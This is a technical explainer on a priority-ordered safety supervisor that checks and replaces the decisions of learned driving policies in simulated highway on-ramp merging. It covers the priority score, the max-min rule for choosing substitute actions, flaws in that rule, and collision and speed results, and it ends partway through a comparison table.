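# Safety supervisors that check learned driving decisions in priority order

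## Highway merging, learned driving policies and runtime checks

A safety supervisor for automated driving is a program that runs between a learned policy and a vehicle. The policy, a neural network trained by trial and error, proposes the next manoeuvre. The supervisor predicts where that manoeuvre would lead over the next second or two, then either passes it on or replaces it. Engineers add this layer because training does not prove that the network will never choose an action that causes a crash. The check is harder when several automated vehicles share a road, because whether one vehicle's action is safe depends on what the others do next. One practical approach is to check the vehicles one at a time, starting with the most urgent. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) proposed such an ordering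 for cars merging onto a highway.

### The merging problem

A car entering a highway from a ramp has to find a gap in the through lane before its short merge lane ends. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the merge lane is 100 metres long and cars start at 25 to 27 metres per second, so a car that keeps its speed has about four seconds to merge. Drivers in the through lane can slow down or pull ahead to make room. If they do neither, the merging car may have to stop at the end of its lane and wait for a gap large enough to enter from a standstill.

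Highway merging is hard to coordinate when automated and human-driven vehicles share the road. It would be fairly easy if every vehicle were automated, because automated vehicles can communicate and follow instructions, but a system can at best predict what a human-driven vehicle will do. Hand-written rules work in simple merging scenes but quickly become impractical in complicated ones. Model predictive control, which searches at every time step for the best controls under a model of the traffic, needs an accurate model of human drivers and a lot of computation. These limitations explain the interest in learned policies.

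### How a driving policy learns

Reinforcement learning improves behaviour by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each time step the learner observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward.

In the merging system, the state is a table of the five nearest vehicles within 150 metres, with their positions and speeds relative to the vehicle that is deciding. The possible actions are turn left, turn right, idle (keep going as before), speed up and slow down. The reward is the sum of four terms: a penalty for a collision, a reward for speed between 10 and 30 metres per second, a reward for keeping more than 1.2 seconds behind the car in front, and a penalty for a ramp car that grows as it nears the end of its lane. The policy maps the state to a probability for each action, and the vehicle draws a new action every 0.2 seconds.

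Most of the consequences of a merge arrive later than the decision that caused them, so the immediate reward is a poor guide. The value function, written V, fills the gap. It estimates the total reward a vehicle can expect from a given state onward if it keeps following its current policy. Later rewards count for less. Chen and colleagues multiply by a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, so a reward 20 seconds away counts for a little over a third of its face value. The advantage of an action then measures how much better things turned out than the value function had predicted:

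$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a car on the ramp is level with a gap, has 60 metres of lane left, and speeds up to merge. The reward for that step may be ordinary, but the new state has a higher value than the old state's estimate, so the advantage is positive and training raises the probability of speeding up in similar states. If the car had slowed down and lost the gap, the advantage would have been negative and training would have lowered the probability of slowing down.

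When several vehicles learn at once, a setting called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), each vehicle's surroundings include other learners whose behaviour keeps changing. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, point out that this breaks the assumption of a stable environment behind the convergence proofs for single learners. The merging system handles multiple learners in two ways. All automated vehicles run copies of one shared network, trained on the experience of all of them, so vehicles can come and go without any redesign. Each vehicle's reward is also averaged over itself and its neighbours.

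The second choice matters because, with one reward averaged over the whole road, a car far upstream loses reward for a crash it had no part in, and the reward does not show which car's action caused the crash. Chen and colleagues also tested this averaged reward. It did reasonably well in light and medium traffic but failed in the densest setting, with four to six automated and three to five human-driven vehicles.

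### From a decision to a path on the road

A low-level controller turns a high-level decision such as "speed up" into steering and throttle. It is a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that corrects according to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The supervisor can try every high-level option because there are only five. To predict where the car will be in a second and a half under each option, it needs a model of the vehicle and a model of the drivers around it.

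The usual vehicle model is the kinematic bicycle model. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, it merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and it assumes that no wheel slips sideways. Position and heading follow from speed, steering angle and wheelbase (the distance between the axles). *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models* (2026) notes that the curvature of the path depends only on steering angle and wheelbase, so the model doesn't capture how a real car runs wide or tightens its turn as speed rises. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) treats the model as valid when sideways acceleration stays below half of what the tyres' grip allows. An ordinary lane change should stay within that limit on dry asphalt but may well exceed it on ice.

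For following the car ahead, simulators commonly use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, set out to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives a driver's acceleration as

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right]$$

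Here *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the current speed, *v*₀ the driver's desired speed, and *s* the gap to the car ahead. The exponent δ, typically 4, sets how acceleration falls as the car nears its desired speed. The desired gap *s*\* consists of a standstill distance, a part that grows with speed, and a part that grows with how fast the car is closing in on the one ahead. On an empty road the equation's last term vanishes and the car accelerates towards *v*₀, but close behind a slower car that term dominates and the car brakes. If comfortable braking is no longer enough, the car brakes harder than necessary until the situation is back under control, which makes the model collision-free.

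MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", models when drivers change lanes. A simulated driver changes lanes only if the car that would end up behind would not have to brake too hard and the driver would gain enough acceleration. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes a "politeness factor" that sets how much other drivers' losses count against that gain, so behavior can range from purely selfish to cooperative.

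These models describe well-behaved drivers. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008) say in *Agents for Traffic Simulation* that traditional traffic models assume rational drivers programmed to avoid collisions, and that any crashes in such simulations have no explanatory or predictive power. In the merging experiments, the same two models simulate the human-driven vehicles and predict their behavior, with 5% random noise added to the simulated driving, so the supervisor gets unusually good forecasts.

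### Why a collision penalty is not enough

The reward already penalizes collisions with a weight of 200, compared with 1 for speed and 4 each for headway and for waiting on the ramp, so the reason for adding a supervisor needs explaining.

Raising the penalty does reduce collisions. In medium traffic, Chen and colleagues measured a collision rate of 0.1 with a weight of 10, and no collisions with a weight of 100 or more. Average speed fell only slightly, from 24.77 metres per second at the lowest weight to 23.62 at a weight of 10,000. But a hundred test episodes in a row without a collision are still compatible with a true crash rate as high as nearly 3% of episodes, which would be unacceptable on a road.

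Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, explain why the method stops working at realistic accident rates. Suppose an ordinary trip earns a reward between −1 and 1, and a crash, which happens with probability *p*, earns −*r*. Crashes then lower the average reward by *pr*. When *pr* is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more manoeuvres can score better than a careful one, so *r* has to be much larger than 1/*p*. But the variance of the reward grows roughly as *pr*².

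If the target is one crash in a billion trips and the penalty for a crash is ten billion points, crashes at the target rate lower the average reward by 10 points per trip, which is enough to matter. But the penalty also raises the standard deviation of the reward above 300,000, when the reward otherwise stays between −1 and 1. Training estimates its updates from sampled trips, and this much noise makes those estimates unreliable. The learner would also need about a billion trips, on average, to encounter a single crash.

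They addressed this by taking the hard limits out of the learned part. A network learns "Desires", such as a target speed and which cars to give way to, and a planner that does not learn finds a path that satisfies fixed safety constraints. They tried this on a double merge, where cars from both sides need to cross over, but they used proprietary software and presented the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. The argument about variance doesn't depend on this result.

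A second problem shows up at much higher crash rates. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues trained pairs of simulated robots to cross small grid maps and kept raising the penalty for colliding with each other. When each robot learned on its own with a simple algorithm, collisions persisted, and on two of the four maps the robots learned to stop trying to reach their targets. An algorithm that took the other robot into account near conflicts did far better at low penalties, but it did not guarantee zero collisions at any penalty.

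Better training methods have since narrowed the gap. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, compute separate training updates for efficiency and safety, then combine them so that they conflict as little as possible. They report near-zero violations in simulated multi-lane traffic, but some violations remain. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, report that a policy's behaviour gets worse on road layouts that were not in its training, and no choice of penalty weight fixes this.

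### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

If the reward cannot rule out a crash, another mechanism has to act directly on the policy's choices. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sort methods for doing this by how they change the action in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

Masking restricts the policy to actions that have already passed a check. The merging system masks two obvious kinds of mistake, which it can detect without predicting what other cars will do: changing into a lane that does not exist, and speeding up or slowing down past the permitted limits. Before the network's scores become probabilities, the software replaces the score of each invalid action with a huge negative number, which makes the action's probability practically zero.

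Replacement methods check an action after the policy proposes it. If the action fails the check, the vehicle receives a substitute, which can be a random safe action or a fixed fallback such as braking. The substitute need not resemble the proposed action. Xu and colleagues classify the 2021 merging supervisor as a replacement method.

Projection also works after the policy has chosen an action, but it changes the action only as much as needed to make it safe. If the policy asks for an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and the safe maximum is 0.5, the car accelerates at 0.5. The common tool is a control barrier function, which limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which is awkward to define when the policy has only five to choose from. For example, it is unclear whether "turn left" is closer to "slow down" or to "speed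 up". Lenka and Bouroche (2023), in *Safe Lane-Changing in CAVs Using External Safety Supervisors*, rule out barrier functions for their lane-changing system partly because its actions are discrete.

Whichever method designers choose, it is only as reliable as its safety check. Krasowski and colleagues require that the check never approve an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one, and that every approved action lead to a state where another safe action exists. Meeting this standard requires a model that covers everything the real surroundings might do. Around human drivers, designers often accept a weaker standard that does not count an unavoidable crash caused by someone else as the system's failure. A supervisor that predicts one likely path for each human driver, as the merging supervisor does, may prevent many collisions, but it cannot offer a guarantee of this kind.

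Krasowski and colleagues also ran all three methods on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. Every method kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. This is mildly encouraging for using replacement in cars, though neither task involves other traffic.

### Where shielding began

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea of correcting a learner from outside into reinforcement learning, under the name "shield". It adapted the idea from earlier work on software that enforces safety rules on a running system. The designer uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, to specify what must never happen, and also supplies a coarse model of the surroundings. Before learning starts, an algorithm treats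 the problem as a game against those surroundings and works out from which states the system can stay safe whatever happens next.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, and up to two litres a second may flow in. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This prevents an overflow, whereas an alarm would sound only once the tank overflowed.

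Alshiekh and colleagues described two places to put the shield. A "preemptive" shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, which amounts to masking. A "post-posed" shield corrects the learner's chosen action only if it is unsafe. The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one. A post-posed shield works on an already trained policy because the policy needs no information about the shield.

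ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended shields to several learning agents in 2021. Their centralized shield monitors all the agents' actions together and changes as few of them as it can. The computation needed to build it grows exponentially with the number of agents, and on their grid maps they could not build one for more than two agents. Their second design, the "factored" shield (Chen and colleagues call it local), divides the map into blocks with a shield for each, and agents join and leave shields as they cross the borders. With four agents on two navigation tasks, training without shields produced about 207 collisions on one task and 14,419 on the other over 20,000 episodes, while training with factored shields produced none. According to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), later researchers let the shields of nearby agents merge as needed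 to reduce communication.

Factored shields are harder to apply to a highway ramp than to a grid. They fall back on a default safe action, which in the grid example is to stay put, but a car travelling at 25 metres per second cannot do that. Every agent in those experiments also obeyed a shield, whereas human drivers do not. The shields require someone to describe the unsafe states in advance, which Lenka and Bouroche consider difficult for lane changing, where the set of surrounding vehicles varies constantly. Chen and colleagues still correct an action after the policy chooses it, but they replace the precomputed map of safe states with a short simulation of nearby traffic at every time step.

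## The 2021 merging supervisor, step by step

A short simulation can show whether a given set of actions, one per automated vehicle, leads to a collision. Finding a set that avoids collisions is much harder, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. With five actions per vehicle, two vehicles have 25 combinations, and six vehicles, the most in Chen and colleagues' densest traffic, have 5⁶, or 15,625. The supervisor has 0.2 seconds before the next decision is due.

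The supervisor avoids this search by checking the vehicles one at a time. It tests the first vehicle's proposed action and tries the alternatives only if that action fails. Once it has chosen an action, it moves to the next vehicle. Six vehicles need six checks if every proposal passes and at most 30 if every proposal fails. If each check simulates the vehicle and five neighbours for eight time steps, 30 checks come to 1,440 vehicle-steps. Simulating every joint action for the eleven vehicles in the densest setting would take about 1.4 million.

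However, the supervisor can miss solutions that need several cars to move together. Suppose a ramp car can merge only if the car in front of the gap speeds up while the car behind the gap slows down. A joint search would find that combination, but a supervisor that decides the ramp car's action first, assuming that the other two cars carry on as before, will veto the merge.

### Masking comes first

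Before the supervisor checks anything, action masking removes invalid options, such as "turn left" for a car in the leftmost lane. In code, the mask has a 0 or 1 for each of the five actions, and the software replaces the network's score for any action marked 0 with a number such as −100,000,000.

The mask matters mostly during training. The policy picks actions at random according to their probabilities, so without a mask it would sometimes pick an impossible one, and the network would learn from a meaningless experience. The mask also limits which actions the supervisor may substitute later.

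Masking reduces the number of joint actions, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Six vehicles with three valid actions each have 729 combinations, whereas checking the vehicles in sequence takes 18 checks. Masking also can't prevent collisions between vehicles.

### The priority score

The supervisor starts with the vehicles that have the least room for error. Chen and colleagues give three reasons for ranking one vehicle above another. A car on the merge lane has a deadline, which a car on the through lane does not. A merging car near the end of its lane is more likely to crash or get stuck. And a car close behind another is more likely to hit it. The priority score of vehicle *i* adds these up:

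$$p_i = \alpha_1 M + \alpha_2 D + \alpha_3 H + w_i$$

The merging term *M* is 0.5 for a car on the merge lane and 0 for any other car. The distance term *D* is *x*/*L* for a car on the merge lane, where *x* is how far along the lane it has travelled and *L* is the lane's length, and 0 otherwise. The headway term *H* compares the gap ahead with the gap the car ought to keep:

$$H = -\log\frac{d_{\text{headway}}}{t_h v}$$

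Here *d*_headway is the distance to the car ahead, *v* is the car's own speed and *t_h* is a threshold of 1.2 seconds. At 25 metres per second, the threshold gap is 30 metres. A car with exactly that gap gets 0, a car with a smaller gap gets a positive number and a car with a larger gap gets a negative one. The last term of the score, *w_i*, is a small random number that breaks ties. Chen and colleagues set all three weights, α₁ to α₃, to 1.

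Take two cars that are both travelling at 25 metres per second. One is 80 metres along the 100-metre merge lane, 40 metres behind a car that has already merged. The other is on the through lane, 8 metres behind the car in front. Leaving out the random term, their scores are:

| | Ramp car | Through-lane car |
|---|---|---|
| Merging term | 0.50 | 0 |
| Distance term | 0.80 | 0 |
| Headway term | −0.29 | 1.32 |
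| Priority score | 1.01 | 1.32 |

The supervisor checks the through-lane car first. Ramp cars do not always come first, even though the paper's first reason is that they should rank higher. The two ramp terms add up to at most 1.5, but the headway term has no upper limit. Halving a gap adds 0.69 to the score, which is more than a car gets just for being on the merge lane. In this example, any through-lane car with less than about 11 metres in front of it would be checked before the ramp car.

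This seems defensible because the through-lane car is a third of a second behind the car in front, while the ramp car has 0.8 seconds of lane left. But the result depends heavily on the weights. *MAPPO-PIS* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reused the score in a later merging system and gave headway a weight of 0.5. With that weight, the ramp car scores 1.16 and the through-lane car 0.66, so the order reverses.

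The headway term has a stranger effect on a ramp car that has slowed down, because dividing by speed makes the car seem to have plenty of room. A ramp car at the end of its lane, moving at 10 metres per second with 40 metres clear ahead, scores only 0.30. A through-lane car at 25 metres per second with a 20-metre gap scores 0.41 and goes first. The distance term was supposed to move the ramp car up the list, because a slow car at the end of the merge lane is about to get stuck.

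A few details matter to anyone coding the score:

- The formula has "log" without a base. The figures above use the natural logarithm, which is also what Python's standard log function computes. With base 10 the ramp car scores 1.18 and the through-lane car 0.57, so the choice of base alone changes the order.
- With no car ahead, the headway is infinite and the score falls to minus infinity. The program needs a cap on the headway, or a ramp car with an empty lane ahead will always come last. It also needs a lower limit on speed, to avoid dividing by zero.
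- The random term has a mean of 0 and a spread parameter of 0.01. If 0.01 is the variance, as the usual notation implies, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the two cars in the example would swap places about once in 70 draws. Cars with nearly equal scores could swap from one time step to the next. Guo and colleagues cut the parameter to 0.001.

The paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* in 2023. Chen published the accompanying code as *MARL_CAVs*, with the supervisor's settings in a configuration file.

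### One pass through the list

Chen and colleagues suggest running the supervisor on a roadside station near the ramp. The station observes the human-driven vehicles and receives a proposed action from each automated one. It then does the following, all within one time step:

1. Compute every automated vehicle's priority score and sort the vehicles from highest to lowest.
2. Take the vehicle at the top of the list and find its neighbours, both automated and human-driven.
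3. Predict the neighbours' paths over the next *T_n* time steps.
4. Predict the vehicle's own path under its proposed action.
5. Compare the paths step by step. If the vehicle comes closer to a neighbour than a set distance at any step, the proposed action is unsafe.
6. Pass a safe action on unchanged. Replace an unsafe one with a substitute and predict the vehicle's path again.
7. Fix that path, remove the vehicle from the list and return to step 2 until the list is empty.

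The station then sends the actions back, and the vehicles carry them out. During training, the system also records the action each vehicle executed, so after a veto the policy learns from the substitute action.

In step 3, the supervisor uses the simulator's driver models, IDM and MOBIL, for neighbouring human-driven vehicles. For automated neighbours it has already checked, it uses the paths it has just fixed. It assumes that each automated neighbour further down the list repeats its action from the previous time step.

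That last assumption is crude because the policy draws a new action every 0.2 seconds, so an action assumed to continue for the whole look-ahead may change almost immediately. This can cause unnecessary vetoes. For example, if a through-lane car was speeding up a moment ago but now proposes to slow down and make room, the supervisor still checks the ramp car's merge against a car that is speeding up.

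The station already has every vehicle's new proposal at this point, so it could use the proposals instead. In a similar system by Guo and colleagues, each automated vehicle plans its path and shares it before the checks begin, so the supervisor only has to predict the human drivers. This should reduce the unnecessary vetoes, but it does not remove the problem, because the supervisor may still replace a vehicle's shared path when that vehicle's turn comes.

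A later check makes errors in the other direction less serious, such as when the supervisor approves a merge because it wrongly predicts that a through-lane car will hold its speed. When the supervisor reaches the through-lane car, it checks that car's actual proposal against the approved merge. Each pair of neighbouring automated vehicles therefore gets one comparison that uses the earlier vehicle's final action. But by then the supervisor can change only the later vehicle's action, and it does not cancel the merge if that vehicle has no good option.

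A high place on the list therefore works much like right of way. The vehicle at the top can take its chosen action if that looks safe given a rough guess about the others, which then have to fit around it. The vehicle at the bottom has the fewest options left, but the supervisor checks it with the best information about its surroundings.

Chen and colleagues assume that human drivers do not collide with one another. Lenka and Bouroche call the approach intuitive and describe the system as the first to use an external safety technique for lane changes by connected automated vehicles, but they object that it does not deal with human drivers who refuse to cooperate. If a driver closes a gap that the model predicted would stay open, the supervisor will have approved an unsafe action.

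The look-ahead *T_n* determines how early the supervisor can detect a conflict. Chen and colleagues give an example with a five-step look-ahead in which two paths first conflict at step four, 0.8 seconds away. With a three-step look-ahead, the supervisor would have approved the same action. If the look-ahead is too short, the supervisor can approve a series of actions that each look harmless until the vehicle has no safe action left. A long look-ahead accumulates errors in the predicted human behaviour and leads to overly cautious vetoes. Chen and colleagues recommend six or seven steps, although their comparison with other methods uses eight, or 1.6 seconds.

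### Choosing the substitute

When the supervisor vetoes an action, it simulates the vehicle's other valid actions and scores each one by its safety margin. The margin of action *a* at step *k*, written *d_k*(*a*), is a distance to surrounding vehicles. What counts is the smallest margin over the whole look-ahead, *m*(*a*), and the supervisor picks the action *a*′ for which this smallest margin is largest:

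$$m(a) = \min_{1 \le k \le T_n} d_k(a), \qquad a' = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \text{valid actions}} m(a)$$

Engineers call this a max-min rule. It ranks each action by its worst moment, so an action that leaves plenty of room for a second and then nearly causes a collision ranks below one that keeps a moderate distance throughout.

When the vehicle changes lanes, the margin is the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead or behind, in either the lane it is leaving or the one it is entering. When the vehicle keeps its lane, whether it speeds up, slows down or idles, the margin is only the distance to the vehicle ahead.

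Suppose the through-lane car from the earlier example is following a human-driven car that travels at a steady 22 metres per second. The policy proposes to speed up. Assume that speeding up and slowing down both change the car's speed by 3 metres per second every second, and measure the gap from bumper to bumper. Over eight steps, the 8-metre gap would shrink as follows:

- If the car speeds up, it hits the car in front at the eighth step, and the smallest gap comes out as −0.6 metres.
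- If it idles, it gains steadily on the car in front, and the gap falls to 3.2 metres.
- If it slows down, the gap never falls below 6.5 metres.

The supervisor vetoes "speed up" and substitutes "slow down".

Guo and colleagues write the margin as the difference between two vehicles' positions along the road. A program that uses this formula has to account for the length of the cars, because if each position marks the centre of a car, two cars touch when the margin is still about one car length.

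### What the rule does not ensure

The rule picks the best available action, which may still be a bad one. Suppose the human-driven car in the example were travelling at 15 metres per second instead of 22. Speeding up would give a margin of −11.8 metres, idling −8 and slowing down −4.2. All three end in a collision, and the rule picks "slow down" because its margin is the largest. That is probably the right choice, since a later and slower crash is better than an early one. But the rule sets no minimum margin, and the supervisor does not run the substitute through the conflict check before committing to it. Chen and colleagues call the substitute "safe", although it is only the highest-scoring action.

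The margin for lane-keeping actions is a more serious weakness, because it depends only on the gap ahead and leaves out the car behind. This affects only the choice of substitute action, since the first check compares the proposed action with all of the vehicle's neighbours.

Go back to the human-driven car at 22 metres per second and bring in the ramp car, which proposes to merge 3 metres behind the through-lane car. Suppose the supervisor checks the ramp car first, as it would with Guo and colleagues' weights. If the through-lane car was idling at the previous step, the supervisor assumes that it will keep idling. Both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, so the gap between them stays at 3 metres and, if the conflict distance is shorter than that, the merge passes. Then comes the through-lane car's turn. Its options are:

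| Action of the through-lane car | Smallest gap ahead | Smallest gap behind |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | −0.6 m | 3.1 m |
| Idle | 3.2 m | 3.0 m |
| Slow down | 6.5 m | −0.8 m |

Idling is the only action that avoids both collisions. The rule instead picks "slow down" because that action leaves the largest gap ahead, but slowing down puts the car in the path of the vehicle that has just received permission to merge.

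With Chen and colleagues' weights, the supervisor checks the through-lane car first. It replaces that car's "speed up" with "slow down" while the ramp car is still in its own lane. It then checks the ramp car's merge against a braking car, predicts a collision and vetoes the merge. The ramp car's substitute is also "slow down", because the nearest vehicle ahead is 40 metres away. But the ramp car has only 20 metres of lane left, and at this rate of braking it would need about 104 metres to stop. The margin measures distances to vehicles, so the end of the lane affects it only if the program treats that end as a parked car.

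The supervisor may still be able to prevent a predicted collision, because it runs again 0.2 seconds later. In that time, braking takes only 6 centimetres off the gap behind the through-lane car. On the next pass, the supervisor would project the car's braking forward, detect that the merging car is about to run into it, and command the merging car to slow down too. Frequent rechecking probably repairs many of the mistakes from a single pass, but it cannot repair all of them, because some situations leave no safe action by the next pass.

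Under these definitions, if the program measures distances along the road as Guo and colleagues do, the rule picks "slow down" whenever there is a car ahead and "slow down" is among the candidates. Slowing down always leaves more room ahead than the other two lane-keeping actions. A lane change cannot leave a larger margin either, because its margin includes the car ahead in the old lane, and a vehicle that changes lanes without braking ends up closer to that car than one that brakes. In practice, then, the rule mostly tells the vehicle to brake, even though it compares up to five manoeuvres. The exceptions are a vehicle at its minimum speed, for which the mask removes "slow down", and a vehicle with no car ahead. Measuring straight-line distance would add another exception, because the sideways distance between lanes would then count in favour of a lane change.

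It also matters whether the supervisor can choose the rejected action as the substitute. In the paper's text, the supervisor searches the "other" valid actions, but the formula includes all of them. Suppose the policy proposes to slow down and the supervisor vetoes this because a car behind would hit the vehicle. Under the formula, "slow down" still has the largest margin, so the supervisor picks the action it just rejected. Excluding the rejected action fixes this case, but if every action leads to a collision with the car ahead and the policy has already chosen to brake, the supervisor has to replace braking with something worse.

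A small change would fix most of this. The supervisor already simulates the vehicle's path under each candidate action, so it could run the full conflict check on all of them and apply the max-min rule only to those that pass. If none passes, it could choose the action that delays the collision longest. In the example with the merging car, this version would choose to idle. It still would not guarantee that a safe action exists at the next time step, because that guarantee requires a different kind of design.

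Later systems kept the original rule. Guo and colleagues use it with the same two definitions of the margin. *Language-Driven Policy Distillation for Cooperative Driving in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to decisions made by a large language model, which acts as a teacher for smaller driving policies. The model proposes an action for each vehicle, the priority-ordered check corrects the unsafe ones, and the small policies learn from the corrected decisions. The check was easy to reuse because it doesn't depend on where a proposal comes from. But the lane-keeping margin in this system also covers only the car ahead, so the teacher's corrected examples can include braking when the car behind is too close.

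## Collisions, speed and look-ahead in the merging experiments

The rule for choosing substitute actions can make a car brake in front of a vehicle that has just merged behind it. How much this matters depends on how often it happens and leads to a crash. Chen and colleagues tested the whole system in simulated traffic, and in the densest setting the supervisor cut the collision rate from 16% of test episodes to zero. This is a large reduction, but the test was too small to show that the true rate is close to zero.

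### The simulated road

The experiments use a modified version of highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. The road is 520 metres long, and the 100-metre merge lane begins at the 320-metre mark. Vehicles start from 12 points along the first 220 metres of the through lane and the ramp, with a random shift of up to 1.5 metres. An episode lasts at most 100 decisions, or 20 seconds, and a collision ends it early. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 500 metres in that time, so an episode covers roughly one group of cars passing one ramp.

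Light traffic has one to three automated and one to three human-driven vehicles. Medium traffic has two to four of each, and dense traffic has four to six automated and three to five human-driven vehicles. Chen and colleagues trained each policy for 2 million time steps, or about 20,000 episodes. They repeated the training with three random seeds (the numbers that start the program's random number generator), which their code notes list as 0, 2000 and 2021.

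For dense traffic, the merging study used curriculum learning, starting the policy from what it had learned in light and medium traffic instead of from scratch. Chen's doctoral thesis (2023), *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Scalable Networked System Control*, which includes the study, reports that this raised the average speed during training from about 18 to 22 metres per second. The policy also learned faster and ended with a higher reward.

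### How far ahead to look

The thesis gives results for eight look-aheads. In light traffic no policy crashed, with or without the supervisor. The results for medium and dense traffic were:

| Look-ahead | Collision rate, medium | Collision rate, dense | Speed, medium (m/s) | Speed, dense (m/s) | Computing time, dense (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0.07 | 0.16 | 20.30 | 21.71 | – |
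| 3 steps (0.6 s) | 0.03 | 0.14 | 24.22 | 22.52 | 14.75 |
| 6 steps (1.2 s) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 24.61 | 22.56 | 23.13 |
| 7 steps (1.4 s) | 0 | 0 | 24.13 | 22.58 | 25.69 |
| 8 steps (1.6 s) | 0 | 0 | 24.08 | 22.73 | 28.13 |
| 9 steps (1.8 s) | 0 | 0 | 24.19 | 23.01 | 31.45 |
| 10 steps (2.0 s) | 0 | 0.03 | 23.74 | 22.52 | 35.93 |
| 12 steps (2.4 s) | 0 | 0.05 | 24.35 | 21.31 | 39.43 |
| 14 steps (2.8 s) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 24.13 | 21.83 | 50.13 |

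With a three-step look-ahead, the supervisor makes almost no difference in dense traffic. Chen attributes this to a "short-sighted" forecast, and simple arithmetic supports that explanation. A car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared for 0.6 seconds slows by only 1.8 metres per second and ends up about half a metre behind where it would have been. Over 1.6 seconds, the same braking slows it by 4.8 metres per second and leaves it 3.8 metres behind, which is enough to avoid many conflicts.

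Chen attributes the poor results at long look-aheads to errors in predicting human drivers, which make the supervisor too cautious. Excessive caution could easily explain the lower speeds at 12 and 14 steps, but less obviously the crashes. The flaw in the substitution rule may be one reason for them, because an unnecessary veto can make a car brake right in front of another.

The assumption that unchecked automated vehicles repeat their last action can cause much larger errors than human drivers do, so human drivers may not be the main source of these errors. If a human driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared, a constant 5% error, the size of the simulator's noise, puts the car about 0.2 metres from its predicted position after eight steps and 0.6 metres after fourteen. If an unchecked automated vehicle was braking at the same rate and now holds its speed, the prediction is wrong by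 3.8 metres after eight steps and by almost 12 metres after fourteen. The published results do not separate the two kinds of error. If the repeated-action assumption matters more, using the vehicles' current proposals in the forecast might make longer look-aheads work better.

With an eight-step look-ahead in dense traffic, the supervisor takes 28.13 milliseconds to run, about 14% of the 200 milliseconds between decisions. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the look-ahead. It also grows with traffic. At eight steps, it is 8.93 milliseconds in light traffic and 17.55 in medium traffic. The light, medium and dense settings average about two, three and five automated vehicles, so each vehicle adds up to about four to six milliseconds of computing time. Growth should be roughly linear because the supervisor checks vehicles one at a time. At the dense-traffic rate, about 35 automated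 vehicles would use up the whole interval on the same computer, leaving no time for communication.

One of the timings is probably a copying error. The thesis gives 14.75 milliseconds for three steps in both medium and dense traffic, but only 14.64 milliseconds for six steps in medium traffic.

### Why the supervised cars were faster

With an eight-step look-ahead, average speed rose from 20.30 to 24.08 metres per second in medium traffic and from 21.71 to 22.73 in dense traffic, even though the supervisor mostly makes cars brake. Chen observed that unsupervised automated vehicles often hesitated to speed up or slow down for merging cars, which held up other traffic. The supervisor also speeds up learning, so the supervised policy may drive better by the end of training.

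The unsupervised policy was also slower in medium traffic than in dense traffic, which is odd. Chen attributes this to the same hesitation. Curriculum learning could be another reason, since the dense-traffic policy started from policies already trained on easier traffic. If so, the large speed gain in medium traffic is partly due to the unsupervised policy being poorly trained, and the smaller gain in dense traffic better shows what the supervisor adds.

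One episode with the trained system shows how cooperation keeps traffic moving. Five seconds in, an automated car on the through lane slows down to open a gap, and a ramp car accelerates towards it. The ramp car has merged by 7.4 seconds. The car that made room stays slow until the gap ahead is comfortable, and by ten seconds it is speeding up again. The learned policy has to propose this sequence because the supervisor cannot arrange a joint manoeuvre.

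For light traffic, the thesis gives two speeds for the eight-step supervisor: 27.72 metres per second in the comparison of look-aheads and 25.72 in the comparison with other methods. The lower figure is closer to the speeds measured at seven steps (25.27) and ten steps (25.89), but the higher one is close to the nine-step speed (27.50). Both are faster than the 23.53 measured without a supervisor. The best rival method averaged 25.70, so the supervised system was either about two metres per second faster than that rival or about as fast.

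### The comparison with other methods

The study also compares the eight-step system with model predictive control (MPC) and three other learning methods. MAA2C and MAACKTR train a policy alongside a value function. MAACKTR also estimates the curvature of the learning problem to choose better updates. MAPPO adds several techniques that make training steadier. The last two rows of the table show results for Chen and colleagues' own policy.

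| Method | Collision rate, medium | Collision rate, dense | Speed, dense (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 0.03 | 0.40 | 21.02 |
| MAA2C | 0.08 | 0.52 | 19.68 |
| MAACKTR | 0.12 | 0.18 | 18.19 |
| MAPPO | 0.02 | 0.34 | 22.41 |
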